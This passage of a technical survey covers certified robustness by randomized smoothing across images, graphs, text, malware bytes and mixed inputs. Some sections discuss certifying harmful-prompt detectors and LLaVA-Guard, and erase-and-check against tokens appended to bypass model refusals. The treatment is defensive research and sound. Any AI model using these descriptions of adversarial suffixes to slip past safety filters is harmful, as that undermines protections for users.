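The Gaussian formula is tight for Gaussian noise, but it is weak here because its worst case is a classifier that needs unrounded values. At a vote share of 0.95, this classifier votes for the class whenever the noisy value of the changed bit is below 0.977. The noisy value is below this limit 95% of the time when the bit starts at 0, but only 48.5% of the time when it starts at 1, so the class loses its majority. To vote this way, the classifier has to distinguish a noisy value of 0.9 from one of 1.0, and rounding turns both into 1. A base classifier that receives only rounded values cannot do this, and the discrete bound excludes it.

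Lee and colleagues generalize this argument. Classifiers that work on rounded values are a subset of all classifiers of the noisy values, and the minimum over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. The discrete certificate is therefore never weaker for the same model and votes. If the base classifier instead receives the unrounded noisy values, either certificate could be stronger, because that classifier has more information and may reach a higher vote share.

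### Binarized digits

Lee and colleagues tested both effects on MNIST, with every pixel rounded to black or white. They trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on images with randomly flipped pixels, and certified the 10,000 test images using 100,000 random copies of each. From seven values of α between 0.72 and 0.96, they chose 0.8, as in the worked example, because it gave the largest mean radius on separate validation images. They calculated these radii with the Gaussian certificate, which favoured that certificate in the comparison. They trained a second network with the same architecture on images with Gaussian noise of the matching σ, without rounding the noisy values.

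| Noise and certificate | Mean certified radius | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped pixels, discrete bound | 3.456 | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 20.2% |
| Flipped pixels, Gaussian formula | 1.799 | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.2% | 11.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise, Gaussian formula | 2.378 | 88.4% | 70.1% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 7.8% | 0% |

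The first two rows describe the same network with the same votes. Changing only the proof nearly doubles the mean certified radius and raises certified accuracy at four pixels from 11.9% to 52.4%. Under the Gaussian formula, the network trained on unrounded Gaussian noise does better than the one trained on flipped pixels, presumably because the extra information in unrounded inputs raises its vote shares, but its results are still well below those from the discrete bound.

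The drop between three and four pixels is small because the required vote share rises only from 0.9922 to 0.9928. The zeros at six pixels result from the limited number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only 0.99993 at the chosen confidence level of 99.9%. The Gaussian radius is then about 2.26, which covers at most five flips.

These radii also hold for attackers who edit the original greyscale image. Rounding treats each pixel separately, so changing one grey pixel flips at most one bit. Lee and colleagues showed by exhaustive search that the discrete bound is still loose at two pixels.

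### Colour photographs

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the same training procedure as Cohen and colleagues, except for the noise. In Lee and colleagues' version, each colour value stays the same with probability α and otherwise switches to one of the 255 other levels. They evaluated every 100th image in the validation set. The last row of the table gives the best result at each radius from the models that Cohen and colleagues released. The vote shares in the second column are calculated as 0.5 + α − β.

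| Share of values kept (α) | Vote share needed for radius 1 | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 66.6% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.898 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.797 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 31.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.697 | 52.4% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 21.8% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.596 | 35.0% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
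| Gaussian noise, best model | – | – | 37.2% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 13.8% |

At radius 1, the best discrete model certifies 53.8% of the images, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. The advantage shrinks to about four percentage points at radius 7. Unlike the first two rows of the MNIST table, this comparison changes the noise, the trained network and the proof together, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from the tighter proof.

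Keeping half the values (α = 0.5) gives the highest accuracy on unaltered images, but a certificate then needs 99.8% of the votes. Keeping a tenth lowers the requirement to 59.6%, but the network misclassifies most images because so few of their values remain. The best α depends on the radius, so the best figures in the table come from different models.

The radii are small for photographs. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, point out that Lee and colleagues count each colour channel as a separate pixel, so a radius of 1 covers a change to only one of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Covering any change to one pixel takes a radius of 3, at which certified accuracy is at most 33.8%. Levine and Feizi also note that the network gets no indication of which values are random.

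### Harmful prompts

Text inputs draw on a much larger set of values than photographs do. Chen and colleagues applied random token replacement to detectors that decide whether a prompt asks for something harmful. They tested 50 harmful requests with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, making a million random copies of each request and keeping each token with probability 0.9. Average certified radii ranged from 1.02 substitutions for a detector built on the language model Vicuna-7B to 2.02 for the one built on GPT-4o.

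These detectors flag a prompt when the average score of its copies exceeds 0.000046, equivalent to about one copy in 22,000 looking harmful, rather than requiring a majority. Chen and colleagues calibrated this threshold on harmless prompts, but they do not present the calibration as an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six representative configurations, the mean certified radius fell to zero.

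This follows from the region calculation, in which a majority certificate for one substitution needs about 999,999 of every million votes with this noise and vocabulary. Even a unanimous vote from a million sampled copies cannot establish that share at 99% confidence. With the low threshold, the score must be slightly above 0.9 for a radius of 1 and slightly above 0.99 for a radius of 2.

The noise also limits how high the score can be. Suppose a request is harmful only because of two tokens. The noise replaces both of them in 1% of the copies, and a detector that judges the content correctly does not flag those copies, so its score is at most 0.99 and its certified radius is at most 1. This limit is reasonable for a short request, because an attacker who replaces both tokens makes the request harmless. Chen and colleagues counted the essential tokens in each request by hand and estimated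 that the average radius should not exceed 2.12. The GPT-4o detector comes close to that.

The gap is much wider for longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of the limit rose to 14.60 substitutions, but a detector built on Llama-3-8B had an average certified radius of 6.62 with a quarter of the tokens replaced. The noise is equally likely to replace any token, so it destroys some essential tokens more often when a prompt contains more of them.

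## Fitting the noise to sparse, categorical and mixed inputs

The noise that Lee and colleagues used on digits and photographs affects every entry in the same way, so it works poorly on graphs, where almost every entry is zero.

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join some pairs of nodes. A classifier can receive it as a table with one bit for each pair, set to 1 if an edge joins them. In the citation graph Cora-ML, the nodes are research papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network assigns each paper to a class by combining its attributes, such as the words it contains, with those of its neighbours.

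The Cora-ML citation graph has 2,810 nodes, so its adjacency matrix has about 7.9 million entries, but the average node has only six edges. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping each bit with probability 0.01 adds about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, which obscure the real citations. Yet a 1% flip rate is too low to guarantee much, because certifying against a single flipped bit at that rate requires 99.5% of the votes.

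### Separate rates for ones and zeros

Bojchevski and colleagues address this by flipping ones and zeros at different rates. A 1 becomes a 0 with probability p₋, and a 0 becomes a 1 with probability p₊. Because zeros are so common, p₊ has to be small, but p₋ can be large. The attacker also has two budgets, r_d for deletions and r_a for additions.

Suppose p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, and the attacker deletes one entry and adds another. A random copy can then show four combinations at the two changed positions:

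| Deleted entry in the copy | Added entry in the copy | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 1/66 |

The greedy filling from the previous section takes the first row, which uses 0.396 of the vote share at x and gives 0.006 at x′. The two middle rows supply the remaining 0.494 needed for a majority at x′ and use the same amount at x. The vote share at x must therefore exceed 0.396 + 0.494 = 0.89.

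The middle rows have the same ratio although their probabilities are very different. This holds in general. The ratio depends only on q, the number of changed positions at which the copy differs from x:

η_q = (p₊/(1 − p₋))^(q − r_d) · (p₋/(1 − p₊))^(q − r_a)

Since q runs from 0 to r_a + r_d, there are r_a + r_d + 1 regions, whatever the size of the graph. If p₊ + p₋ is less than 1, the ratio falls as q rises, so the regions are already in the right order for the greedy filling.

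The next table gives the vote share needed when the attacker makes only one kind of change. For comparison, the second column is for noise that flips every bit with probability 0.1.

| Changed entries | Every bit flips at 10% | Deletions, with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01 | Additions, with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.697 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | 0.816 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.889 | 0.990 |
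| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.933 | 0.9994 |

Deletions are easier to certify than additions because the noise often deletes the same entries from x. After two additions, only 36% of the copies of x′ have lost both added entries, so a majority at x′ must include votes from copies that still contain at least one. Copies of x almost never contain either entry, so the votes at x provide very little information about how the base classifier treats copies that do.

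### Certified radii on a citation graph

Bojchevski and colleagues certified a standard graph network on Cora-ML against changes to the node attributes, using a million random copies and a confidence level of 99%. When they used the same rate for flipping zeros and ones, 10% was the highest rate that kept accuracy reasonable.

| Noise | Mean certified deletions | Mean certified additions |
|---|---|---|
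| Every bit flips at 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ones flip at 60%, zeros at 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Ones flip at 80%, zeros at 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Ones flip at 80%, zeros never | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The deletion and addition figures in each row apply separately. The largest certified number of deletions always assumes no additions, and the certified limits are smaller when an attacker does both.

In the last row, the noise only deletes entries (p₊ = 0). Certifying r deletions then requires a vote share above 1 − p₋^r/2, and certifying r additions requires one above 1/(2p₋^r). At p₋ = 0.8, a vote share of 99.1% is enough to certify 18 deletions. Certifying three additions requires 97.7%, and four can't be certified even with a unanimous vote, because fewer than half the copies of x′ would have lost all four added entries.

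This may still be a good trade. On many networks, an attacker can add edges more easily than remove them. As with the spam filter, a certificate computed around the attacked graph then has to cover deletions.

Changes to edges are harder to certify against than changes to attributes. Most papers have few citations, so a few new edges to papers of another class can outweigh the real ones. The noise also has to be much weaker. In an experiment that covered edges and attributes together, Bojchevski and colleagues set p₊ to 0.00002 and p₋ to 0.4 for the edges. By the count used above, this adds only about 158 random edges to Cora-ML. With these settings, certifying a prediction against one deleted edge takes 80% of the votes, but certifying it against one added edge takes 99.998%. They conclude that none of the three graph networks they tested is really robust, especially to changes in the edges.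 The network that did best against attribute changes was also not the one that did best against edge changes.

Sparse noise also helps on images, though the gain is smaller. On black-and-white digits, reducing p₊ from 0.2 to 0.1 while keeping p₋ at 0.2 clearly increased the number of images certified against deleted pixels and left the number certified against added pixels about the same.

### From four days to milliseconds

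Counting regions only over the changed positions also makes the older certificate much faster to compute. Lee and colleagues sorted the copies by how many entries of the whole input differ from x and from x′, so the number of regions could grow with the square of the input's length. The input for a graph with n nodes has n² entries, so there could be on the order of n⁴ regions.

For entries with more than two values and a single replacement rate, Bojchevski and colleagues need 2r + 1 regions. With separate rates for zeros and other values, they need at most (r + 1)². On ImageNet with 256 colour levels, the calculation for one noise setting took Lee and colleagues about four days. Bojchevski and colleagues' method takes 2.5 milliseconds and gives the same certified accuracies. An earlier shortcut based on divergences took 28 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 36% at one changed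 value, compared with 54% for the other two methods, and zero at seven.

These times leave out the random copies, which now dominate the cost. On Cora-ML the whole procedure took about half a second per node.

### Different noise for different parts of the input

Edges and attributes tolerate different amounts of noise, so it makes sense to give each group its own noise rates. Noise that varies across the input is called anisotropic. Bojchevski and colleagues compute the regions of each group separately and then multiply their probabilities. If one group has m regions and the other n, the combined certificate has up to mn regions.

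Suppose that bits in group A flip with probability 0.2 and bits in group B with probability 0.4. Certifying one flip in A then requires a vote share above 0.875, while one flip in B requires only 0.667. One flip in each group gives 2 × 2 = 4 regions and a required share of 0.9125. With a single flip rate, the position of a change does not matter, but here a certificate for any one flip must cover a flip in A, so it still requires 0.875. Extra noise on B enlarges the guarantee only if the attacker has a separate budget for B, or if the classifier barely uses B and loses no votes to the extra noise.

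For the harmful requests repeated five times, Chen and colleagues estimate that even a detector that recognised every copy with its harmful content intact would have had an average radius of only 7.96 substitutions. Noise that spares the important words could raise this limit. But the attacker can change the words used to calculate importance, and they describe a tractable and tight certificate for such noise as an open problem.

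### Random tokens or a mask symbol

Noise on text can replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary or with a fixed mask symbol. Let β be the probability that the noise replaces a token. With a mask symbol, the copies fall into two groups. If the noise masks all r positions that the attacker changed, which has probability β^r, the copy is equally likely from x and from x′. If any of them stays visible, the copy reveals which text it came from. In the worst case, all the votes from these revealing copies are lost at x′, so the vote share there is at least

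p − (1 − β^r)

This bound does not depend on vocabulary size. Vocabulary size does matter when the noise uses random tokens, because a random replacement may match the attacker's token, or the attacker's token may be changed back to the original. This makes it harder to tell from the noisy copy whether the input was attacked. With β = 0.6, certifying one substitution requires 70% of the votes for a vocabulary of 4 tokens, 84% for 11 tokens and 89.999% for 50,001 tokens, compared with 90% for masks.

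Chen and colleagues prove that random tokens never give a smaller radius than masks at the same vote share, as long as β is at most 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. The proof converts masked text into randomly replaced text, without knowing the original, by replacing each mask with a random token and occasionally replacing a visible token as well. With the right probabilities, the result has exactly the same distribution as text produced by random replacement. Any classifier of randomly replaced text can therefore also classify masked text by converting it first. The masking bound is a minimum over a larger set of classifiers, so it cannot be higher than the bound for random replacement.

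By a similar argument, a smaller vocabulary gives a bound at least as good, again only while β is not too large. At β = 0.9 and a vote share of one half, the larger vocabulary gives the better bound for one substitution: 0.30 with four tokens, compared with 0.15 with three. With three tokens and this much noise, each wrong token appears in 45% of the copies and the right one in 10%, so seeing a token in a copy is evidence that it is not the original.

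The difference almost vanishes for real vocabularies. Chen and colleagues compared the two bounds for 50,257 tokens at six vote shares and two values of β, using the very low detection threshold from the previous section. The radii differed in one of the twelve cases. At β = 0.25 and a vote share of 0.93754, random tokens gave a radius of 2 and masks gave 1, because a radius of 2 with masks requires a share of 0.937546.

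The choice then depends mainly on which noise the base model handles better. For instance, the detector built on Llama-3-8B had a higher average radius with masks (1.82) than with random tokens (1.54).

### The worst case as a packing problem

Both bounds are solutions of the knapsack problem from the previous section. Each noisy copy z is an item whose weight P(z) is the probability of generating z from x, and whose value Q(z) is the probability of generating it from x′. The worst base classifier corresponds to the selection of items with total weight p and the lowest total value. In the fractional version, the selection may include part of an item.

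A deterministic classifier must take each item whole or leave it, which gives the 0–1 version. Consider a text of one token and a vocabulary of three, with noise that keeps the token half the time and otherwise picks one of the other two:

| Token in the copy | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original token | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third token | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attacker's token | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose sampling shows that the vote share is at least 0.8. The fractional solution takes the first two items and a fifth of the last, which gives a bound of 0.6. But the total weight of whole items can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a deterministic classifier whose vote share is at least 0.8 must have a share of 1. The 0–1 bound is therefore 1, and no substitution can change any vote.

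The example also shows why Chen and colleagues require a weight of at least p, rather than exactly p, in the 0–1 version. Usually, no set of whole items has a weight exactly equal to the lower limit obtained from sampling.

The 0–1 problem has no greedy solution in general, so the algorithm goes through the items one by one and stores the lowest cost C(w) for every total weight w reached so far. Each new item z updates C(w) to the smaller of C(w) and C(w − P(z)) + Q(z). The list of weights grows so quickly that the algorithm is practical only for tiny inputs.

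Adding information may be a more promising way to tighten the bound. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the vote share at several reference inputs and requiring the worst classifier to match all of them. This would rule out many far-fetched classifiers, but it turns the packing problem into a general linear program, and they leave open how to solve it at a useful scale.

### Why two separate certificates do not combine

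Some inputs have a discrete part and a continuous part, such as a caption with a photograph or a form with categories and amounts. Delattre and colleagues smooth both parts at once, using random replacement on the discrete part and Gaussian noise on the continuous part.

Radii certified for each part of a mixed input while the other part is held fixed cannot be combined into a sound certificate against changes to both. For example, suppose an input has one bit and one number, both 0. The noise flips the bit with probability 0.2 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the number, and one class gets 95% of the votes. That class keeps at least 80% if the attacker only flips the bit and at least 67% if the attacker only raises the number by 0.6, so neither attack succeeds alone. But a base classifier could vote for the class when the noisy number is below 1.50 if the noisy bit is 0, and below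 0.35 if the noisy bit is 1. The class would then get 95% of the votes at the original input but only 43.7% when the attacker makes both changes.

This classifier is the worst case for the combined attack. It votes for the class when the joint likelihood ratio, which is the product of the ratios for the two parts, is high. A high ratio for the number can offset a low ratio for the bit, so the limit on the number depends on the bit, and the rule can't be written as a separate limit on each part.

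### A formula with one unknown

Let δ be the distance by which the attacker moves the continuous part. Write P(u) and Q(u) for the probabilities of a noisy discrete part u before and after the attack, and η(u) for their ratio P(u)/Q(u). The certificate of Delattre and colleagues first finds the number c for which

Σ P(u) Φ(c + (σ/δ) ln η(u)) = p

and the lowest possible vote share after the attack is then

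Σ Q(u) Φ(c + (σ/δ) ln η(u) − δ/σ)

In the example, u is the noisy bit, η is 4 or 1/4, and c is about 1.85. The left side of the first equation rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows, so the equation has exactly one solution, which bisection finds. This works because the Gaussian noise breaks the ties between discrete copies.

The lowest share never rises as δ grows, so only the largest permitted distance needs checking. For the discrete part, noise that treats all tokens alike makes attacks with the same number of changes equivalent. In the example, the certificate covers shifts of just under 0.5 when one flip is allowed, compared with 0.82 when none is.

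If the attacker does not change the discrete part, every η is 1 and c equals Φ⁻¹(p). The lowest share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which is the Gaussian bound from the first section. As δ/σ approaches zero, each Φ in the first sum approaches 0 or 1, except for copies tied at the threshold. The formula then fills the discrete regions from the highest ratio downwards, as the greedy solution does.

### Census records and harmful memes

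Delattre and colleagues first tested the certificate on Adult, a dataset of census records with numerical and categorical fields, using a linear classifier that predicts income. When the attacker could not change any categories, certified accuracy was above 30% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.9 in the standardized numerical fields. When the attacker could also change two categories, no certificate reached beyond a radius of 0.75.

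Delattre and colleagues mainly apply their method to LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether a text and an image together break a written safety policy. The test cases come from Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures. In one, the caption "Look how many people love you" and the picture are each harmless, but together they form an insult. They kept 400 cases in which the model flagged only the combination. Certifying the caption or the picture alone is pointless in these cases, since the model labels neither "unsafe" on its own.

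The attacker may append tokens to the text and change the image within an ℓ2 distance. The method first pads every text to a fixed length, so an appended token counts as a substitution. The comparison covers about 100 cases where at least one method gave a nonzero certificate, so the averages overstate the typical certificate.

| Smoothing | Mean certified image radius | Mean certified number of appended tokens |
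|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

Covering both channels thus loses little on average. The method certifies fewer cases at larger joint budgets. With σ = 0.5, it certified 38% of cases against three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, and almost none against five tokens.

These radii depend on the same 0.0046% threshold that Chen and colleagues used. With σ = 1, lowering the threshold from 50% to this value adds 3.91 to any image-only radius, so these radii are not comparable with those of a majority vote.

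The threshold also complicates a comparison with MMCert, an earlier method that gives the model random subsets of the words and image patches. When half of them were kept, an average of 12% of the copies looked unsafe, and Delattre and colleagues report that none of 100 cases passed the threshold. The average could not be 12% if every case were below 0.0046%, so MMCert must have been tested against a much stricter threshold. Their explanation for its low scores is still plausible, since a random subset can easily omit one of the few words or details that make the combination harmful.

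When the attacker can substitute tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covers only 0.33 substitutions on average, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. The noise must then cover the whole text, including the words that carry the meaning. At σ = 0.5 and a replacement rate of 25%, the smoothed filter flagged 94% of unaltered cases when the noise was confined to the appended region, but only 34% when it covered the full text.

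## Certificates from masking and deleting parts of a sequence

Changing a word does not affect copies of the text in which that word is missing. The previous section used this fact for noise that masks each position independently. The original version of the method keeps a fixed number of positions visible. Later versions delete positions instead of masking them, so the certificate also covers attacks that make the input longer or shorter.

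### Counting the copies that an attack can reach

Suppose an input has d positions. Each random copy shows k of them, chosen uniformly, and has a mask symbol everywhere else. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the visible positions. If the attacker changes r positions, C(d − r, k) of these choices avoid all of them. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed position is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k)

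As with independent masking, the winning class can at worst lose all its votes on the copies that show a change. Its vote share p then falls by at most Δ, and it keeps its majority if

p − Δ > 0.5

When d = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.95, Δ is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 for one change. For two changes, it is 1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 0.447, which leaves a vote share of at least 0.503. A third change raises Δ to 0.601, so the certified radius is 2.

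Since p is at most 1, a radius of r is possible only if more than half of the copies mask every changed position, however accurate the base classifier is. If the runner-up's vote share p_B is also known, the condition p − p_B > 2Δ can replace the one above, but the same limit applies.

Levine and Feizi introduced the method for images and called it randomized ablation. On MNIST, with 45 of the 784 pixels visible, the smoothed classifier labelled about 97% of test images correctly, and more than half of the images had a certified radius of at least 8 pixels. With 45 visible pixels, the formula requires a vote share of about 0.88 to certify a radius of 8, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius of 12. Accuracy fell to about 32% when five pixels were visible.

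The network has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore encode a pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0). Black is then (0, 1) and white is (1, 0).

Their median radius was 8 on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for Lee and colleagues, who replace pixels with random values. The ImageNet gap is even larger than it looks, because Lee and colleagues count changes to each colour value separately rather than whole pixels. The advantage probably comes from the network rather than the proof, since at a moderate noise level masks give no better bound than random values for the same vote share. Masking marks which pixels are missing, so the network can still classify images with many more pixels removed.

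### Masked words

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to words. Their method, RanMASK, certified more than half of the texts in the news dataset AG-News against changes to any five words, and more than half of those in SST2, another text classification dataset, against changes to any two. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking in the same way to certify models that rank texts.

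Five words is close to the limit for AG-News, where the average text has about 38 words. If four of 38 words are visible, the probability that a masked copy shows no changed words is 0.554 when five words are changed and 0.487 when six are. Heavy masking lowers accuracy somewhat. According to *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK classified 96.2% of AG-News texts correctly with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked.

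*MaskPure* also reports a median certified radius of 1 for RanMASK with 40% of the words masked, and for its own method with only 10% masked. These radii cannot be worst-case certificates for a majority vote, because a changed word would be visible in 60% and 90% of the copies, respectively, which is enough for a worst-case base classifier to reverse the vote.

Like other Hamming-distance certificates, those based on masking do not cover inserted or deleted words.

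### Proving robustness through a common subsequence

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues delete each element of the input independently with probability p_del and join the remaining elements. Although the noise only deletes elements, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions, because deletions can turn two different inputs into the same sequence. For example, once the noise deletes "now" from "now claim your free prize", it can produce the same sequences as it does from "claim your free prize".

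The proof compares the received input x with another input x′ using their longest common subsequence z, the longest sequence that can be obtained from both by only deleting elements. Here |x| denotes the length of x.

The noise deletes every element of x outside z with probability p_del^(|x| − |z|). The winning class has vote share p, so its votes on copies with all those elements deleted make up at least p − 1 + p_del^(|x| − |z|) of all votes.

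The same copies can also come from x′. Suppose m elements of z remain. The corresponding pattern of deletions has probability p_del^(|x| − m)(1 − p_del)^m for x and p_del^(|x′| − m)(1 − p_del)^m for x′. The second probability is p_del^(|x′| − |x|) times the first, whatever the value of m. The vote share at x′ is therefore at least

p_del^(|x′| − |x|) · (p − 1 + p_del^(|x| − |z|))

If the attacker substitutes r elements, the original and altered sequences have equal length and z is at most r elements shorter than x, so the vote share is at least p − 1 + p_del^r. Masking each position independently gives the same bound, and masking a fixed number of positions gives a slightly weaker one. In the example with 20 positions, a copy with a fixed number masked avoids two changes with probability 0.553, compared with 0.75² = 0.5625 for independent deletions at the same average rate.

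The bound is safe but not always tight. For example, the longest common subsequence of "win cash" and "cash win" is one word, so with p_del = 0.9 the bound allows for a drop of up to 0.1 in the vote share. Deletion produces different copies of the two texts only when both words remain, which happens 1% of the time, so the share can actually fall by at most 0.01. Huang and colleagues found the exact worst case intractable to compute for edit distance.

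### Radii for each kind of edit

Let ν be the vote share that the winning class needs. As in the spam example, x is the input that the classifier receives, possibly after an attack. Rounded down, the radii are:

| Edits available to the attacker | Certified radius | Maximum for p_del = 0.9 and ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | ln((1 − p)/(1 − ν)) / ln p_del | none |
| Deletions, with or without insertions | ln(ν/p) / ln p_del | 6 |
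| Any set that includes substitutions | ln(1 + ν − p) / ln p_del | 6 |

With ν = 0.5, the first two formulas give the same conditions as those of Bojchevski and colleagues for noise that only deletes graph entries. If x is instead the unaltered original that an attacker could change, the formula for pure insertions applies to pure deletions, and vice versa.

*RS-Del* derives ν from adjustable thresholds. The smoothed classifier returns the class y with the largest value of p_y − η_y, where p_y is the vote share of class y and η_y is its threshold. With two classes, y wins when p_y − η_y exceeds (1 − p_y) − η_other, which gives

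ν = (1 + η_y − η_other)/2

For more than two classes, the paper's equation for ν is sound but stricter than necessary when the thresholds differ. No rival class can have more than 1 − p_y of the votes, so the two-class formula with the smallest rival threshold would be enough. When the thresholds are equal, both formulas give ν = 0.5.

The maximum of 6 comes from setting p = 1, when the second and third formulas both require p_del^r to be at least 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.478, no base classifier can have a certified radius of 7 at this deletion rate. Insertion-only attacks have no such maximum, because every copy of the original is also a possible copy of the longer text received. If all copies of the longer text get the same label, so do all copies of the original.

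### Malware in bytes

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that classifies a program as malicious or benign from its raw bytes. They trained it on shortened files and certified each file at 95% confidence using 4,000 random copies. On Sleipnir2, a dataset of Windows programs, the network without smoothing had 98.9% accuracy. The table shows the results with smoothing for attackers who can insert, delete and substitute bytes.

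| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Maximum possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

With a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Checking every file within that distance would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the network. A class needs 97.4% of the votes to be certified at that radius, even though each copy of a one-megabyte file keeps only about 5,000 bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that clues such as file size and byte frequencies remain after the deletions, and that other clues occur more than once in a file. On VTFeed, a second malware dataset, accuracy fell more sharply, from 98.9% without smoothing to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

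For comparison, the widely used tool YARA recognizes malware by fixed rules, and 83% of its matches on a sample of VTFeed programs depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the median radius of 137 is only about 0.06% of a file, and several published attacks change thousands or millions of bytes.

Most of the medians equal the maximum, so better base classifiers would hardly raise them, but changing the threshold can. Attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious, so Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for the malicious label to 5%. They also made the base classifier stricter, which kept false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 bytes, while the median for benign files fell from 137 to 10. The share of missed malware stayed at about 7%.

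In the same experiments, deletion had higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius when the same share of bytes was masked or deleted, even against attackers limited to substitutions. The network also learned more slowly from masked files. One pass through the training data took about 28 minutes with 90% of the bytes masked and six minutes with 90% deleted, because deletion leaves much shorter inputs.

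### Malware in machine instructions

A disassembler can group a program's bytes into machine instructions, most of which take several bytes. When Huang and colleagues deleted whole instructions at a rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137. The radius hardly changes because the formulas for it contain only the vote share, the threshold and the deletion rate.

The guarantee now covers 137 edited instructions, and each edit can replace all of an instruction's bytes. It doesn't automatically cover 137 arbitrary byte edits, because a changed byte can alter where the disassembler divides the code into instructions, just as a typo can change several tokens.

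### Edit-distance certificates for text

In *CERT-ED*, the source of the spam example, Huang and colleagues extend the method to more than two classes by using the runner-up's vote share p_B. For attackers who can make any kind of edit, the radius is

ln(1 − (p − p_B)/2) / ln p_del

rounded down. With p = 0.62, p_B = 0.10 and p_del = 0.9, this certifies two edits, while the formula based on p alone certifies only one.

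They compared word deletion with RanMASK on five datasets, using the same language model, RoBERTa, as the base classifier.

| Dataset and average length | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 38 words | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews, 231 words | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin, 228 words | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
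| LUN news, 270 words | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews, 385 words | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions, so it is not the same guarantee as an equal radius from deletion. Deletion also gave better accuracy on all the datasets with longer texts. Huang and colleagues think that the many mask symbols in longer texts may confuse the base model, while masking may help on short texts because it preserves their length. Film reviews have small radii for their length, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can reverse their meaning.

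The spam filter's median radius of 6 is the maximum for a deletion rate of 90%. Longer messages could tolerate a higher rate, so *AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues, varies the rate with length. The simpler of its two methods keeps a roughly constant number of words. If it keeps 22 words of a 500-word message, the deletion rate is 95.6%, and the maximum radius against substitutions rises from 6 to 15.

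The fixed-rate formula would be unsound here because an attacker who changes the length also changes the deletion rate. The ratio between a copy's probabilities at x and x′ then depends on how many words remain. If x′ is shorter than x, it has a lower deletion rate, and copies with more words become relatively more likely. The proof therefore sorts the shared copies by length and assigns the votes greedily, starting with the copies that contribute least to the vote share at x′. It repeats this for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius.

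On SpamAssassin, the mean certified radius rose from 5.03 at the fixed rate to 6.25. It reached 12.35 with the second method, which tunes the number of remaining words separately for each range of message lengths. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9% with the second method. On film reviews, the best mean radius was only 2.86, compared with 2.35 at the fixed rate. (The results table in *AdaptDel* lists both datasets under wrong names, but their baseline accuracies match those in *CERT-ED*.)

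### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Attackers add tokens to harmful prompts to try to get past a language model's refusals. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, certifies a safety filter against such additions without using random copies of the prompt. If an attacker can append up to 20 tokens, the method runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by erasing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

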